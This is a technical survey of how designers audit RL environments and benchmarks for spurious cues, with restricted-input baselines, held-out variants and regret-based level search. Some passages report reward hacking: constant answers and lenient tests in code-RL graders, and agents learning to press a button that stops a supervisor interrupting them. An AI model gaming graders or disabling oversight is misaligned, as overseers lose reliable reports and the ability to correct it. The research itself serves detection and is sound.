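Zarov and colleagues also provide evidence that checks before training aren't enough. They audited the environments before training, but many kinds of fault first appeared in the model's attempts rather than in code review. They eventually merged 305 fixes, including repairs for constant answers in 16 environments. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) studied a different fault, tests that accept wrong code, and found it in 22.4% of 49 programming tasks with one attacking model and 57.8% with a stronger one.

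### Rules that agents satisfy without guidance

A related check is to measure how often an agent follows a rule it was not trained to follow. *Satisfaction Is Not Explanation* (Bacchiani, 2026) studies rules such as "reach the goal and never press the button", written in temporal logic, which describes the order of events in an episode. Some of the paper's agents trained only on the task reward, which the rule did not affect, so for those agents the paper measures compliance without guidance.

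In one version of an office-delivery game, every such agent satisfied the rule. In a game where pressing a button prevents a supervisor from interrupting the agent, 47 of 50 agents learned to press it and never satisfied the rule. In a third game, all 50 satisfied the rule half the time. These agents had still learned the task, so the figures don't show how often a random or scripted policy would satisfy the rule.

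Bacchiani also calculates an "environmental floor", which is easy to mistake for that baseline. The floor is the smallest fraction of successful episodes in which a given clause makes no difference, across policies that satisfy the whole rule often enough. In a taxi game, for example, one clause required the agent to visit a maintenance point after a warning. Every agent satisfied it by never triggering the warning, so the clause made no difference. The floor is useful in an audit because, in small games, a program can calculate it from the game's rules without training an agent.

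### What the audit can miss

The feature table covers only the features someone thought to list. *Seeing is not Believing* (2023) notes that finding spurious correlations usually takes domain knowledge. The list also grows quickly if it includes combinations, since 20 features form 190 pairs and 1,140 triples. Suppose the cheese is on the left when the floor and the sky have the same colour, and on the right when they differ. As with the words in the pizza sentences, neither colour may predict anything by itself. An auditor who compared the cheese's position with one feature at a time would then miss the pattern, which is one reason to search levels automatically as well.

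The audit also can't show whether an agent will use a detected cue. When exceptions were rare in Cheese on a Dish, agents were much more likely to pursue the dish if six input grids marked it instead of one. The extra grids don't change the levels, so the feature tables, entropies and script scores would be the same for both versions, apart from chance differences.

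## Agents trained with part of the input removed

A learning agent can find cues that are missing from the auditor's feature table, because training reinforces any pattern that raises its reward. The designer can test for such cues with a restricted-input baseline. She hides the part of the observation that the task is supposed to require, trains an agent on the rest using little compute, and compares its return with chance and with the return of an agent that sees everything. If the restricted agent does well on new levels, the remaining input contains a cue that can replace the hidden part.

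### Hiding the coin

In CoinRun, the designer would stop drawing the coin but leave it in the level, so that touching it still gives a reward of 10 and ends the episode. The designer would then train a new agent from scratch. Erasing the coin only after training would be a different test, since a network that has always seen coins might fail just because the picture looks unfamiliar.

An agent trained without seeing the coin should score almost as well as a normal one. It still sees the ground, the obstacles and the end wall, and the coin is always next to that wall, so an agent that gets there safely can touch the coin without seeing it. This is inferred from the game's rules and is not a reported result. Langosco and colleagues calculated an invisible-coin rate, but it concerned coins that were moved at test time.

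Cobbe and colleagues trained policies on completely masked observations to find the trivially achievable score in each Procgen game, which can serve as the chance level. At the hard setting, these policies score about 5 out of 10 in CoinRun, 4 in Maze and 2 in Ninja. Their usual network has no memory, so with a masked picture it could only choose actions at random in fixed proportions. That seems to be enough to reach the coin in about half of CoinRun's levels.

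These scores don't reveal which games have an artifact. Ninja's mushroom is always at the end of the level and Maze's cheese is at a random spot, yet the blind policy does better in Maze. Some mazes are only 3 by 3 cells, so a wandering mouse soon finds the cheese, while Ninja demands well-timed jumps. To learn about the coin, the designer has to hide only the coin. The fully blind score can then serve as the zero point:

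share recovered = (restricted − blind) / (full − blind).

If the coin-blind agent averaged 9.6 and a normal agent 9.8, the share would be 4.6/4.8, or about 96%. If the coins were placed at random, the share should be much lower, though probably not zero, since an agent running right would reach some by chance.

A high share shows that some other cue can replace the coin, but not which one. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2020), a survey of methods for finding flaws in language datasets and models, makes the same point about partial inputs. The designer can narrow down the cue with a second run that also hides the end wall. If the agent still does well, it doesn't need to see the wall either, and the direction of travel is probably enough.

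Removing an object from the agent's input also requires removing any other sign of it on the screen. In Keys and Chests, for example, an agent that cannot see keys could still tell from the icons of collected keys when it had picked one up.

It is practical to train several agents with part of the input removed. Cobbe and colleagues recommend training for 25 million timesteps on Procgen's easy levels, and a run of that length took about 3 hours on one graphics processor, compared with 24 hours for a standard run on hard levels.

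### Questions about houses the agent never sees

Much of the early evidence comes from tasks that combine vision and language. In EmbodiedQA, an agent starts at a random place in a simulated house and must move around to answer a question such as "What color is the car?" In *Blindfold Baselines for Embodied QA*, Anand, Belilovsky and colleagues (2018) trained models given only the question. The simplest found the same question in the training set, or the one sharing the most words with it, and gave its most frequent answer. Another averaged numerical representations of the question's words and fed the result to a linear classifier.

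The table shows the percentage of correct answers for agents that started 10, 30 or 50 actions from the object. The last row is from a later paper, *Revisiting EmbodiedQA* (Wu, Jiang and Yang, 2019).

| Method | 10 actions | 30 actions | 50 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the most common answer | 17.2 | 17.2 | 17.2 |
| Lookup, question only | 48.5 | 48.5 | 48.5 |
| Word average, question only | 50.3 | 50.3 | 50.3 |
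| Best agent with vision, 2018 | 53.6 | 46.2 | 44.3 |
| Wu and colleagues' agent with vision, 2019 | 52.9 | 48.0 | 47.3 |

The question-only models did worse than the best sighted agent only when that agent started almost next to the object. They did so well partly because many questions had one answer that was clearly more common than the others, even though the dataset excluded the questions with the most predictable answers. It also helped that all but 6 of the 933 test questions appeared in the training set, where they referred to other houses.

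Accuracy varied widely by type of question, which the average doesn't show. One run of the word-average model got 53% of colour questions and 52% of location questions right, but only 9% of questions about what was on, above, below or next to something. Questions of this last type were rare in training and had more varied answers. An auditor should therefore break down a restricted agent's score by type of level or question.

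Anand and colleagues concluded that existing agents were not using their surroundings effectively. The answer scores support this, but Wu and colleagues found that such agents did walk towards the object. Their agent finished 1.5 metres closer to the object when it started 30 actions away and 2.4 metres closer when it started 50 actions away, while the question-only model got no closer. They proposed judging agents on both answer score and navigation distance. Navigation distance can reveal that an agent never looks for the object, but an agent could still walk up to the object and then answer from the question alone.

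### One kind of input at a time

In *Shifting the Baseline*, Thomason, Gordon and Bisk (2018) applied the method to three benchmarks. They retrained the networks of published agents with the images, the language or both replaced by zeros, so that only the input differed. In the navigation tasks, every agent still received its previous action and information about which moves were possible.

The table shows success rates in buildings the agents had not trained in. The simple baselines give the most common answer in question answering and move randomly or nearly randomly in navigation.

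| Task | Simple baseline | Best agent with one kind of input | Full agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| EmbodiedQA, answering | 19.8% | 48.8% (question) | 64.0% |
| IQUAD V1, answering | 41.7% | 43.5% (images) | 88.3% |
| Room-to-Room, navigation | 16.3% | 22.1% (instructions) | 19.6% |
| THOR-Nav, navigation | 1.5% | 7.5% (images) | 18.1% |

The paper reports gains of up to 29 points over published baselines, the largest being the rise from 19.8% to 48.8% in the first row. However, EmbodiedQA's creators had not published a baseline for answering alone, so Thomason and colleagues supplied the most-common-answer figure.

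The first two rows show how much the construction of the questions matters. An agent given only one kind of input recovers 66% of the full agent's advantage over the simple baseline in EmbodiedQA, but only 4% in IQUAD V1. IQUAD V1 uses randomly generated scenes to prevent agents from scoring well by giving common answers. Its two types of yes-or-no question have each answer half the time, and its counting questions have four equally common answers. Guessing therefore averages (50 + 50 + 25)/3, or 41.7%, and the question-only agent scored exactly that.

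In Room-to-Room, an agent follows written directions, such as "walk past the bar and turn right", through photographs of real homes. The agent that saw only the directions beat the full agent, but this result depended on the training method. It came from the runs in the table, where training always moved the agent along the correct route, whatever it had chosen. When agents instead followed their own choices during training, the full agent reached 21.8% and the best restricted agent 13.9%, which was below the simple baseline. If Thomason and colleagues had used only the second method, they might have concluded that the directions were of little use without images.

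In *Diagnosing the Environment Bias in Vision-and-Language Navigation*, Zhang, Tan and Bansal (2020) trained an agent with its image features replaced by zeros. It succeeded on 38.5% of routes in buildings it had trained in and 41.0% in new ones. With images, the same agent succeeded on 56.1% and 47.5%, so vision added 17.6 points in familiar buildings but only 6.5 in new ones. In new buildings, the agent without images also beat five of the ten earlier agents with images that the paper lists.

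This agent still had the directions and a map-like graph of which viewpoints connect, and a person could follow "turn left and go straight" with the same information. The agent's 41.0% therefore shows how much of the benchmark can be solved without vision, but it does not show that the benchmark's creators made a mistake.

Zhang and colleagues used the blind agent to find out why sighted agents did worse in new buildings. Since the gap disappeared without images, they suspected that agents had learned what particular buildings looked like. They replaced the raw image features with estimates of which kinds of object were in view, and success in new buildings rose to 53.3%, 12.3 percentage points above the blind agent.

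### Constant answers

Giving the same answer every time is the extreme case, because it uses none of the input. Scripted checks catch only the constant answers that an auditor thinks of, so Zarov and colleagues also looked for constant answers during training. Every one to three days, they searched 10,000 to 100,000 of their language model's attempts for large clusters with exactly the same score. They treated such a cluster as a probable sign of a constant answer, because honest attempts at a complicated program rarely pass exactly the same tests. The 53 WebAssembly attempts with identical scores formed one such cluster.

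The method works only if scores can take many values. In CoinRun, every success pays exactly 10, so a cluster there means nothing.

Some trivial policies vary their output by copying the input. In one task that Zarov and colleagues audited, the model had to propose the ingredients for making a given chemical, and the grader measured how similar the proposal was to the true ingredients. Returning the chemical unchanged scored 0.67 because a chemical resembles its own ingredients, while genuine but incorrect attempts averaged between 0.37 and 0.59.

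A constant answer can also score well because the scoring rule is lenient. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, examined a benchmark called Aegis, which asks a language model which agents in a group conversation made mistakes. On a measure that gives partial credit for incomplete or overlong lists, blaming every agent scored 49.2% and GPT-4.1 scored 50.0%. The designer can fix this by changing the scoring rule, without changing the conversations. When Xu and Gao counted only exactly correct lists, the same answers scored 1.5% and 20.7%.

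### Prior knowledge

A CoinRun agent starts with random weights, so whatever it knows about coins comes from its training levels. A language model has already been trained on a large amount of text. It can give a good answer about the height of a refrigerator in a video without seeing the video, so a good answer is little evidence about how the questions were generated.

Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, separate such knowledge from patterns in the questions. They split a benchmark into five parts, trained a text-only model on the questions and answers in four, and scored it on the fifth. They did this five times, holding out a different part each time, so every question had a score from a model that had not trained on it. They then subtracted the score the model got before this training.

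| Benchmark | Before | After | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench | 24.7 | 42.7 | 17.9 |
| CV-Bench | 47.3 | 60.3 | 13.1 |
| MMStar | 24.2 | 29.5 | 5.4 |
| VideoMME | 29.2 | 33.4 | 4.1 |
| MMMU | 34.2 | 33.6 | −0.7 |

VSI-Bench and CV-Bench, where the text-only model gained most, generate their questions from templates, much as a level generator produces levels. More than half of VSI-Bench's counting questions have the answer "2". In CV-Bench's questions about which object is closer, books were the right answer in 60 of the 64 questions where they were an option, and a bookcase in none of 42. GPT-4o answered 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions in MMMU, a collection of university-level questions, correctly without the images. But the text-only model learned almost nothing from training on MMMU's other questions, so GPT-4o probably relied on knowledge rather than on patterns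 in the questions.

Brown and colleagues also trained a video model on 10,000 new questions from VSI-Bench's templates, set in other rooms. Its benchmark score rose by 20.4 points with the video and by 18.8 points without it. A designer who saw only the first number might overestimate how much the model had improved at understanding space.

An agent trained with part of the input removed can still score well for legitimate reasons. In VSI-Bench's questions about object size, the best predictor by far was the average size of that kind of object. Dishwashers barely vary in size, in real kitchens as well as in the benchmark, so a model that learns their average size from the other questions has learned a fact about the world. An agent that finds a hidden exit by searching the outer walls may also be relying on a legitimate regularity. The designer therefore still needs her list of promises to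 decide whether a high score is a problem.

### Cues that need two inputs

Low scores are harder to interpret than high ones, because the restricted agent may have been too weak or may have lacked half of the cue. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, constructed a clear example of the second problem. The task is to decide whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. They added a code word to each sentence, and the two words together determine the answer:

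| Word in first sentence | B in second | D in second | F in second |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Implies | Neither | Contradicts |
| C | Contradicts | Implies | Neither |
| E | Neither | Contradicts | Implies |

Each code word occurs once with each answer. In a dataset of just these nine pairs, a model given only one of the words can do no better than the one-in-three chance rate. With both words, it can answer every pair correctly without understanding any sentence.

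Feng and colleagues found a milder version in a real dataset. A model that saw only the second sentence answered 70.1% correctly. Adding the last noun of the first sentence raised this to 74.6%, eliminating about 15% of the errors. For example, the model learned that "camera" in the first sentence and a crying boy in the second usually mean a contradiction, because people facing cameras in the training sentences tend to smile. Feng and colleagues consider the noun useless to a human reader, though a person guessing carefully might use it the same way.

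In a game, the choice of what to hide determines which joint cues the test can detect. In the maze where the floor and sky colours together reveal the cheese's side, an agent that sees only one of the colours can't learn the side from it. If only the cheese is hidden, the agent still sees both colours and can learn the cue.

But hiding the whole object can conceal a cue that involves it. Suppose each maze has a red cheese and a yellow cheese at random places, and only the one with holes gives a reward. The holes are always in the red cheese in forest levels and in the yellow cheese in desert levels. An agent that can't see the cheeses will miss this pattern, and so will one that sees the cheeses but not the holes or the scenery. The designer has to hide only the holes, which determine the reward, and leave everything else in view.

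### Available cues and used cues

A high restricted score shows that a cue is available, but an agent with the full input may not use it. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) credits Srikanth and Rudinger with asking in 2022 whether language models use such cues when they have the full input. Xu and Gao's experiments show how large the gap between a cue's availability and its use can be.

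One study examined 311 recordings of an agent playing a text game. The benchmark's creators had inserted an error at one step of each recording and let the agent continue. A model then had to find the error. In 310 of the recordings, inserting the error also made the agent's written reasoning stop right after the faulty step. Anyone could therefore find the error in those recordings by picking the last step with reasoning, without reading the reasoning itself. A simple classifier that read each step separately found the error in all 311.

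GPT-4.1 read the whole recordings and found only 58.8% of the errors, so it was clearly not fully exploiting these cues. Xu and Gao then filled the later steps with plausible reasoning, which moved the stopping point to the end of the recording without moving the error. GPT-4.1's accuracy fell by 4.2 points and Claude Sonnet 5's by 9.0.

By contrast, two smaller models that Xu and Gao had trained on the benchmark's own labels scored between 99.7% and 100% on the original recordings but lost between 31 and 99 points when the stopping point moved. The restricted test had correctly shown that a model could learn this cue from the labels, but finding out which models had learned it required moving the cue.

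## Test levels built to separate the cue from the goal

A held-out variant is a version of the generator that the designer never uses in training and in which a suspected cue no longer correlates with the goal. The version of CoinRun that places the coin randomly is one example. The designer can run a trained agent in such levels to see whether it follows the cue or the goal.

### Building a variant

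Suppose a designer suspects that her CoinRun agent is heading for the end of the level instead of the coin. She generates some ordinary levels and copies each one, moving only the coin. If the agent behaves differently in the copies, she can attribute the difference to the coin's position.

The coin has to be reachable, which a solver can check, and reaching it should take only skills the agent has practised. If the coin is behind the start, the agent has to run left, which it rarely needed to do in training, so a failure would be weak evidence about its goal. A ledge halfway through the level is a better place, if the agent can reach it with a jump it already makes in ordinary levels. But the coin shouldn't be on the route to the end, because an agent that ignored coins would touch it anyway.

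The designer should record whether the agent reaches the coin, the end of the level, or neither, because an agent that misses the coin earns 0 whether or not it reaches the end.

| Result in the changed levels | What the designer can conclude | What to do next |
|---|---|---|
| Reaches the goal and not the proxy | The agent doesn't depend on this cue in these levels | Test other cues |
| Reaches the proxy and not the goal | The agent follows this cue, or something that goes with it | Add exceptions to the generator |
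| Reaches both | Little, if the goal is on the way to the proxy | Use levels where the two routes separate |
| Reaches neither, but does well in the unchanged levels | The change disrupted the agent, for an unknown reason | Make an equally unfamiliar change that leaves the cue intact |
| Reaches neither, and does badly in the unchanged levels too | Nothing about its goal | Train it for longer |

### The opponent's paddle in Pong

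In Pong, two players each move a paddle up and down to return a ball, and a player scores when the other misses. In the Atari version, the agent controls one paddle and the game controls the other. The game's paddle follows the ball up and down, so its height is a good guide to the ball's height.

Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, measured how closely the height of the opponent's paddle matches the height of the ball. They ran a random player for 100,000 frames, recorded both heights every tenth frame and found a correlation of 99.6%. The agent's paddle is 16 pixels tall and moves over a range of 156 pixels. If the ball's height is spread evenly over a similar range, a player who sees only the opponent can estimate it with a typical error of about 4 pixels. A paddle centred on that estimate would usually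 be level with the ball.

Delfosse and colleagues noticed the cue because they had built an agent whose decisions they could read. The agent receives a list of objects and their positions, and fixed formulas calculate relations between the objects, such as distance. A small neural network learns to choose actions from these relations, and the researchers then convert it into a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions. In the Pong example they inspected, the tree based its move on the vertical distance between the two paddles and made little use of the ball. They suggest that the opponent may be a more reliable cue than the ball because the ball flickers on the screen.

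They then tested trained agents in a variant where the opponent is invisible but keeps playing. Both this agent and ordinary image-based agents fell to about the level of random play.

In another variant, the opponent freezes after it returns the ball and stays still until the agent hits it back. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, tested agents trained with six methods on this variant. The scores below are the agent's points minus the opponent's, in a game to 21.

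| Training method | Ordinary Pong | Opponent freezes |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | 19 | −15 |
| MDQN | 20 | −16 |
| i-DQN | 19 | −18 |
| C51 | 5 | −13 |
| PPO | 18 | −15 |
| IMPALA | 9 | 6 |
| Random play | −20.6 | −20.6 |

Five of the six methods produced agents that lost heavily to an opponent that should be easier to beat. The exception was IMPALA, whose agents won by a smaller margin than most in ordinary Pong but lost little when the opponent froze, so an agent can learn to play without depending much on this cue.

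Freezing the opponent is a better test than hiding it. An agent that has always seen two paddles may play badly with one because the picture looks strange. When the opponent freezes, every object keeps its usual appearance, but the cue is wrong when the agent needs to know where the ball is. An agent that relies on the cue should then make a predictable mistake by moving its paddle towards the height that matches the frozen opponent's position.

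The scores record only who won each point, so they don't show whether the agents made this mistake. *Better Decisions through the Right Causal World Model* (Dillies, Blüml and colleagues, 2025) illustrates one miss, in which the agent can't see the opponent, moves down and fails to catch the ball. Comparing the height of the agent's paddle with the heights of the ball and the frozen opponent over many points would give stronger evidence.

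Delfosse and colleagues also retrained their agent with the opponent removed from its list of objects. It scored 17.5 in ordinary Pong, compared with 17.2 before, and could also play when the opponent was invisible. This confirms that an agent can win the variant without knowing where the opponent is, but it doesn't show that the new agent is good at adapting, since the two versions look the same to it.

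They call the original fault goal misalignment, but by the definitions used earlier it looks more like a failure of skill, as with the Pong agents that relied on a frame counter. An agent that misses the ball because the opponent has stopped may still be trying to return it.

### Why the importance maps were misleading

Delfosse and colleagues also made importance maps (also called saliency maps) for the image-based agents. The maps highlighted the ball and both paddles, as you would expect for an agent that plays Pong properly. Yet the same agents could hardly return a ball when the opponent was invisible.

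A map of this kind shows which parts of the picture affect the agent's choice, but not what the agent uses them for. For example, an agent might use the ball's horizontal position to decide when to move and the opponent's height to decide where to go. The map would highlight both objects, and it would look much the same for an agent that used the ball for both decisions.

Dillies and colleagues encountered the same correlation with a program that works out a game's rules by fitting equations to the numbers in the game's memory. Using about 8,000 steps of recorded play from Pong, the program produced a rule in which the opponent moves at the ball's vertical speed. This rule matches nearly all of the recording and is simpler than the true one, which compares the opponent's height with the ball's. They suggest having the program change the ball's speed and check whether this directly changes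 the opponent's movement. More recordings of ordinary play would contain the same correlation.

### Easier versions of Atari games

The frozen opponent is part of HackAtari, a collection of more than 224 variations of over 33 Atari games. Its creators, Blüml and colleagues, couldn't edit the games' proprietary source code, so they change numbers in a game's memory while it runs. To freeze the opponent in Pong, their program checks the ball's horizontal speed and, whenever the ball is moving towards the agent, overwrites the opponent's vertical position with its previous value.

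Earlier researchers tested agents on harder versions of their games, so a lower score might have reflected only the extra difficulty. Most HackAtari variations make a game easier or change only its appearance. If people do at least as well in a variation as in the original, difficulty is a poor explanation for an agent's lower score.

Blüml and colleagues tested agents in 32 variations of 17 games. Most of the agents had trained for 200 million frames on the original games, and none had trained on the variations. The table shows some of the results, with the original game's score before the arrow and the variation's score after it. The last column is from a study of people playing the same games.

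| Game | Change | PPO | IMPALA | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | All the cars stand still | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 | 18 → 36 |
| Frostbite | The ice floes are lined up and still | 301 → 9 | 281 → 0 | 1,373 → 7,540 |
| Kangaroo | No monkeys or coconuts | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 | 460 → 2,431 |
| Breakout | The paddle and ball are red | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 | 8 → 10 |
| Space Invaders | The shields are 3 pixels to the right | 1,406 → 1,158 | 11,514 → 8,252 | 238 → 287 |
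| Ms. Pac-Man | A different maze | 7,225 → 357 | 3,652 → 631 | 997 → 674 |

Every type of agent did worse on average in the variations. Of the agents that learn from the screen, IMPALA held up best, and its average over the variations stayed above that of expert human players. But in 10 of 15 selected games, each with one variation, IMPALA's performance fell by more than half. Blüml and colleagues think details of IMPALA's training method probably explain its better results, though they didn't test this.

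They also tested agents that receive a list of objects instead of the raw picture. Colour changes hardly affected these agents, but most gameplay changes still caused large drops in performance. The agents with readable decision trees had the smallest overall drop, about 20%, and lost less than 30% in 9 of the 15 games. An object list removes some irrelevant visual detail, but it still includes the opponent in Pong.

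Two modified versions of Freeway show how much a result can depend on the exact change. The agent guides a chicken across a road, and in both versions all the cars stand still, but in different places. In the version in the table, PPO's score fell from 31 to 8 and IMPALA's rose from 33 to 35. In the other, PPO's rose to 39 and IMPALA's fell to 11. A designer who tried only one version would have reached the wrong conclusion about one of the agents, so it's worth testing a suspected cue with several variants.

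### The comparison with people

In the study of people, 160 participants each played one of the 15 games online. Blüml and colleagues analysed the results of 128 of them (eight or nine per game), after excluding those who had dropped out, stopped playing or had technical trouble. The paper elsewhere gives the number as 134. Participants practised the original game for 10 to 15 minutes, then played it for 15 minutes and the variation for another 15.

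Their scores rose sharply in 11 games and clearly in two more. Scores fell slightly in Bank Heist, where the variation adds police cars and so isn't obviously easier, and fell further in Ms. Pac-Man. Blüml and colleagues suggest that the Ms. Pac-Man players were tired, or had learned routes that worked only in the old maze.

The study supports the claim that most of the variations are no harder, but its design favours the human players over the agents. Everyone played the original first, so they had practised for nearly half an hour before they reached the variation. Unlike the agents, they could also keep learning during the test. At least some knew what to expect, since the sample information page for Freeway states that all the cars have stopped. Having half the participants play the variation first would have separated the effect of practice from the effect of the change.

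Practice could account for small gains, such as the rise from 8 to 10 in Breakout, but probably not for the largest, such as the fivefold rise in Kangaroo.

The measure of change also needs care. Blüml and colleagues subtract the score of random play, R, from the player's score, M, in each version:

change = [(M_variation − R_variation) − (M_original − R_original)] / |M_original − R_original|.

The formula corrects for variations that raise every agent's score. In a version of Asterix with a different character, for example, random play earns about 2,060 points instead of 220. PPO's score falls 35%, from 8,588 to 5,594, but the formula gives a drop of 58%.

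In Pong, the people lost by 15.2 points on average in the original game and by 12.2 against the frozen opponent, which counts as a 55% improvement. PPO went from winning by 18 points to losing by 15, a drop of 85%. The people and the PPO agents therefore did about equally badly against the frozen opponent. The comparison shows that the change didn't hurt the people, but it doesn't show that they were good at Pong.

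### Shortcuts and unfamiliar pictures

Blüml and colleagues attribute the drops to shortcuts, meaning that agents choose the right actions for the wrong reasons. But even a network that uses the right objects can fail because its input looks different from anything in training. Some of their results fit this explanation better.

In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out blocks. When Blüml and colleagues made all the blocks red, PPO scored 413, slightly more than its usual 391. When they made the paddle and ball red, it scored 4. PPO receives the picture in greyscale, so the new colour only changes how bright the objects look. Most likely, the network could no longer find the ball or its own paddle. An agent that received black-and-white masks marking the objects scored 259 before this change and 256 after it.

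Changing the colours in River Raid had a similar effect. PPO's score fell from 16,186 to 368, below the 1,476 that random play earns. The score of the agent with black-and-white masks barely changed, from 7,958 to 7,850.

These agents depend on a colour or brightness that never varied in training. Brightness in Breakout isn't a substitute goal, though some people would call depending on it a shortcut too. Varying the colours in training can fix a failure of recognition, but it would do nothing about an opponent that always follows the ball.

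The zeros in Kangaroo have yet another explanation. The player is supposed to climb to a captive baby kangaroo, but Delfosse and colleagues point out that punching monkeys on the bottom floor earns more in total, so agents tend to stay there and punch. The variation removes the monkeys, which were the agent's main source of points. The agent had learned the behavior that was rewarded, so the problem is the reward function rather than a misleading cue.

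Kangaroo also shows that the score is a poor measure of whether an agent reaches the goal. When Delfosse and colleagues separately measured how often their agents completed the level, they found that the image-based agents earned fairly high scores without completing it, while an agent with an extra reward for getting closer to the baby completed it every time.

The frozen opponent in Pong is better evidence of a misleading cue, because nothing on the screen looks new. Unfamiliarity could still contribute to the drop in performance, since the agent rarely or never saw a motionless opponent while the ball was coming towards it. The designer could add a control in which the opponent has a new colour but still follows the ball. If the agent plays well in the control and badly when the opponent freezes, the wrong cue is the likelier cause. If it fails in both, the designer can't tell whether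 the cue or the unfamiliarity is responsible.

### When a test changes two things at once

A variant can also differ from the training levels in ways the experimenter didn't intend. Jacob Hilton noticed such a mismatch in the tests of the published CoinRun agent. The agent had trained on the original game, which draws grey squares in the top left of the picture, but jbkjr and Langosco based their test levels on the Procgen version, which doesn't. The tests therefore moved the coin and removed the squares at the same time.

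This matters most for their conclusion that the coin had little influence on the critic. If the network used the squares at all, removing them might have changed its internal activity, whatever happened to the coin. Hilton also noted that the researchers used the changed levels both to select which patterns of activity to study and to measure how much those patterns affected the critic's estimate. A pattern that responds to coins might have been too weak in those levels to be selected, even if it still had some influence.

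He suggested selecting the patterns in unmodified levels and measuring their influence in modified ones. He also mentioned that trained agents were available for both versions of the game, so one could test the effect of the version.

Testing two changes one at a time separates their effects. Suppose an agent gets the coin in 98% of levels in the old version of the game with the coin at the end, 90% in the new version with the coin at the end, and 40% in the new version with the coin moved. Someone who compared only 98% with 40% would attribute the whole 58-point drop to the coin's position, but the 90% result shows that 8 of those points came from the change of version.

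### Tuning on a variant

A variant stops being held out once the designer uses its results to make decisions about training. Suppose she trains 20 agents that would each get the coin in 70% of the variant's levels in the long run, and tests each on 100 levels. By chance, the best of the 20 will score about 79% on average. If she picks that agent and reports its score, she overstates its success rate by about 9 points.

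Fresh levels from the same variant would correct this error, but they wouldn't show whether she had adapted her training to the variant's rule. If the variant always puts the coin halfway through the level, she might choose a training method whose agents check the middle and the end and miss coins anywhere else.

Blüml and colleagues expect something similar if HackAtari becomes popular, because researchers may develop agents that do well on its particular variations. They still think that an agent trained only on the original game probably has the intended goal if it can handle enough variations.

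The designer can build several variants that break the cue in different ways. She can use some while changing the generator and keep the others for a single final test. If she changes the training because of that test, she needs a new variant for the next test.

### Pilot runs before the main training

Testing on a held-out variant requires a trained agent, so it can't be part of an audit done entirely before training. The designer can approximate such an audit by training a few small agents on the unchanged generator and testing them in the variant before the main run.

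If the pilot agents play well in ordinary levels but run past the moved coin, she has good reason to change the generator. If they go to the coin, she has learned less, because the outcome can vary with the random seed. If an agent learns the proxy in 20% of runs, the chance that it does so in none of five pilot runs is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. Bringing that chance below 5% would take 14 runs, or about 42 hours on one graphics processor at Procgen's easy setting.

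The pilot runs also have to last until the agents are competent, because an agent may not pick up a false cue before then. The main agent may have a larger network or train for longer than the pilot agents, so the designer should repeat the test on the main agent after training.

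## Searching for regularities no one suspected

A held-out variant can only test a cue that somebody already suspects. To find other cues, the designer can have a program search for levels where the agent does badly even though a good return is possible. If a mouse ignores cheese outside the corner, mazes with the cheese elsewhere should turn up among its worst levels, even if nobody thought to check the cheese's position.

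The program should look for high regret, the gap between the best possible return in a level and the return the agent gets there. A low return isn't enough, because no agent can get any reward if walls seal off the cheese. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* tried searching for low returns. In most runs, the cheese was unreachable in about 80% of the mazes the search collected, compared with 18% of ordinary mazes. Agents trained on these collections did badly even in ordinary mazes.

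*Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (2020) introduced training on levels chosen for high regret. The method trains two agents in the same levels and estimates the first agent's regret as the second agent's best return minus the first agent's average return. A third network learns to design levels that widen this gap.

### What the minimax regret theorem guarantees

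Ordinary training looks for the policy with the highest average return. The minimax regret objective instead looks for the policy whose largest regret in any level is as small as possible:

minimize over π: max over θ in Θ of [max V(·, θ, R) − V(π, θ, R)].

In the 5 by 5 grid, a mouse that stays in the corner loses 0.59 when the cheese is two cells away. If 2% of the training levels are like this, its average loss is about 0.012, so allowing a slack of 0.05 in average loss doesn't rule out the proxy. The mouse's largest regret is still 0.59, however rare these levels are, so allowing the same slack in largest regret does rule it out.

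The theorem in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* generalizes this. If training ends at a policy whose largest regret is within ε of the smallest achievable value, then the policy's average true return on any distribution of levels from Θ is within ε of the best possible. The distinguishing share α doesn't appear in this result.

The agent can see which level it is in, so one policy can play every level perfectly, and the smallest achievable value is 0. A policy within ε of that value has a regret of at most ε in each level, so its average regret is also at most ε. Conversely, a policy within ε of the best on every distribution must have a regret of at most ε in each level.

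The theorem limits how much reward the agent loses, but not which goal it pursues. For example, with a slack of 0.01, a mouse could still visit the corner first every time if the detour reduces its reward by only 1%.

The guarantee is also weaker when the agent can't see the whole level. Suppose two levels look identical, each with two doors. The cheese is behind the left door in one and the right door in the other, and opening the wrong door ends the episode. If success earns a reward of 1, every policy has a regret of at least 0.5 in one of these levels. The lowest possible maximum regret is therefore 0.5, so reducing a regret of 0.4 in some other level wouldn't improve the objective, even if the agent could play that level perfectly. This matters for games like CoinRun, where the agent sees only its surroundings. The paper suggests refining the objective so that training keeps reducing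 regret in the other levels.

Finally, the theorem assumes a search that can find the worst level in Θ for any policy. If the search only finds levels whose regret is within δ of the worst, the guaranteed limit on the loss rises from ε to ε + δ, and δ is not known for practical searches.

### Level replay and ACCEL

Prioritized level replay searches by keeping the levels where the agent seems to do worst. According to *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (2021), it doesn't create levels itself but selects among those the generator has already produced. The version in the 2025 experiments keeps a buffer of 4,096 levels and repeats two kinds of round:

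1. In about two-thirds of rounds, the generator makes new levels. The agent plays them without learning from them, and the program estimates its regret in each. Levels with high enough estimates go into the buffer and push out those with the lowest.
2. In the remaining rounds, the program draws levels from the buffer. The agent plays them and learns from the results, and the program updates its regret estimates.

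*Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2022) gives the probability of drawing each level from the buffer:

P = (1 − ρ)P_S + ρP_C.

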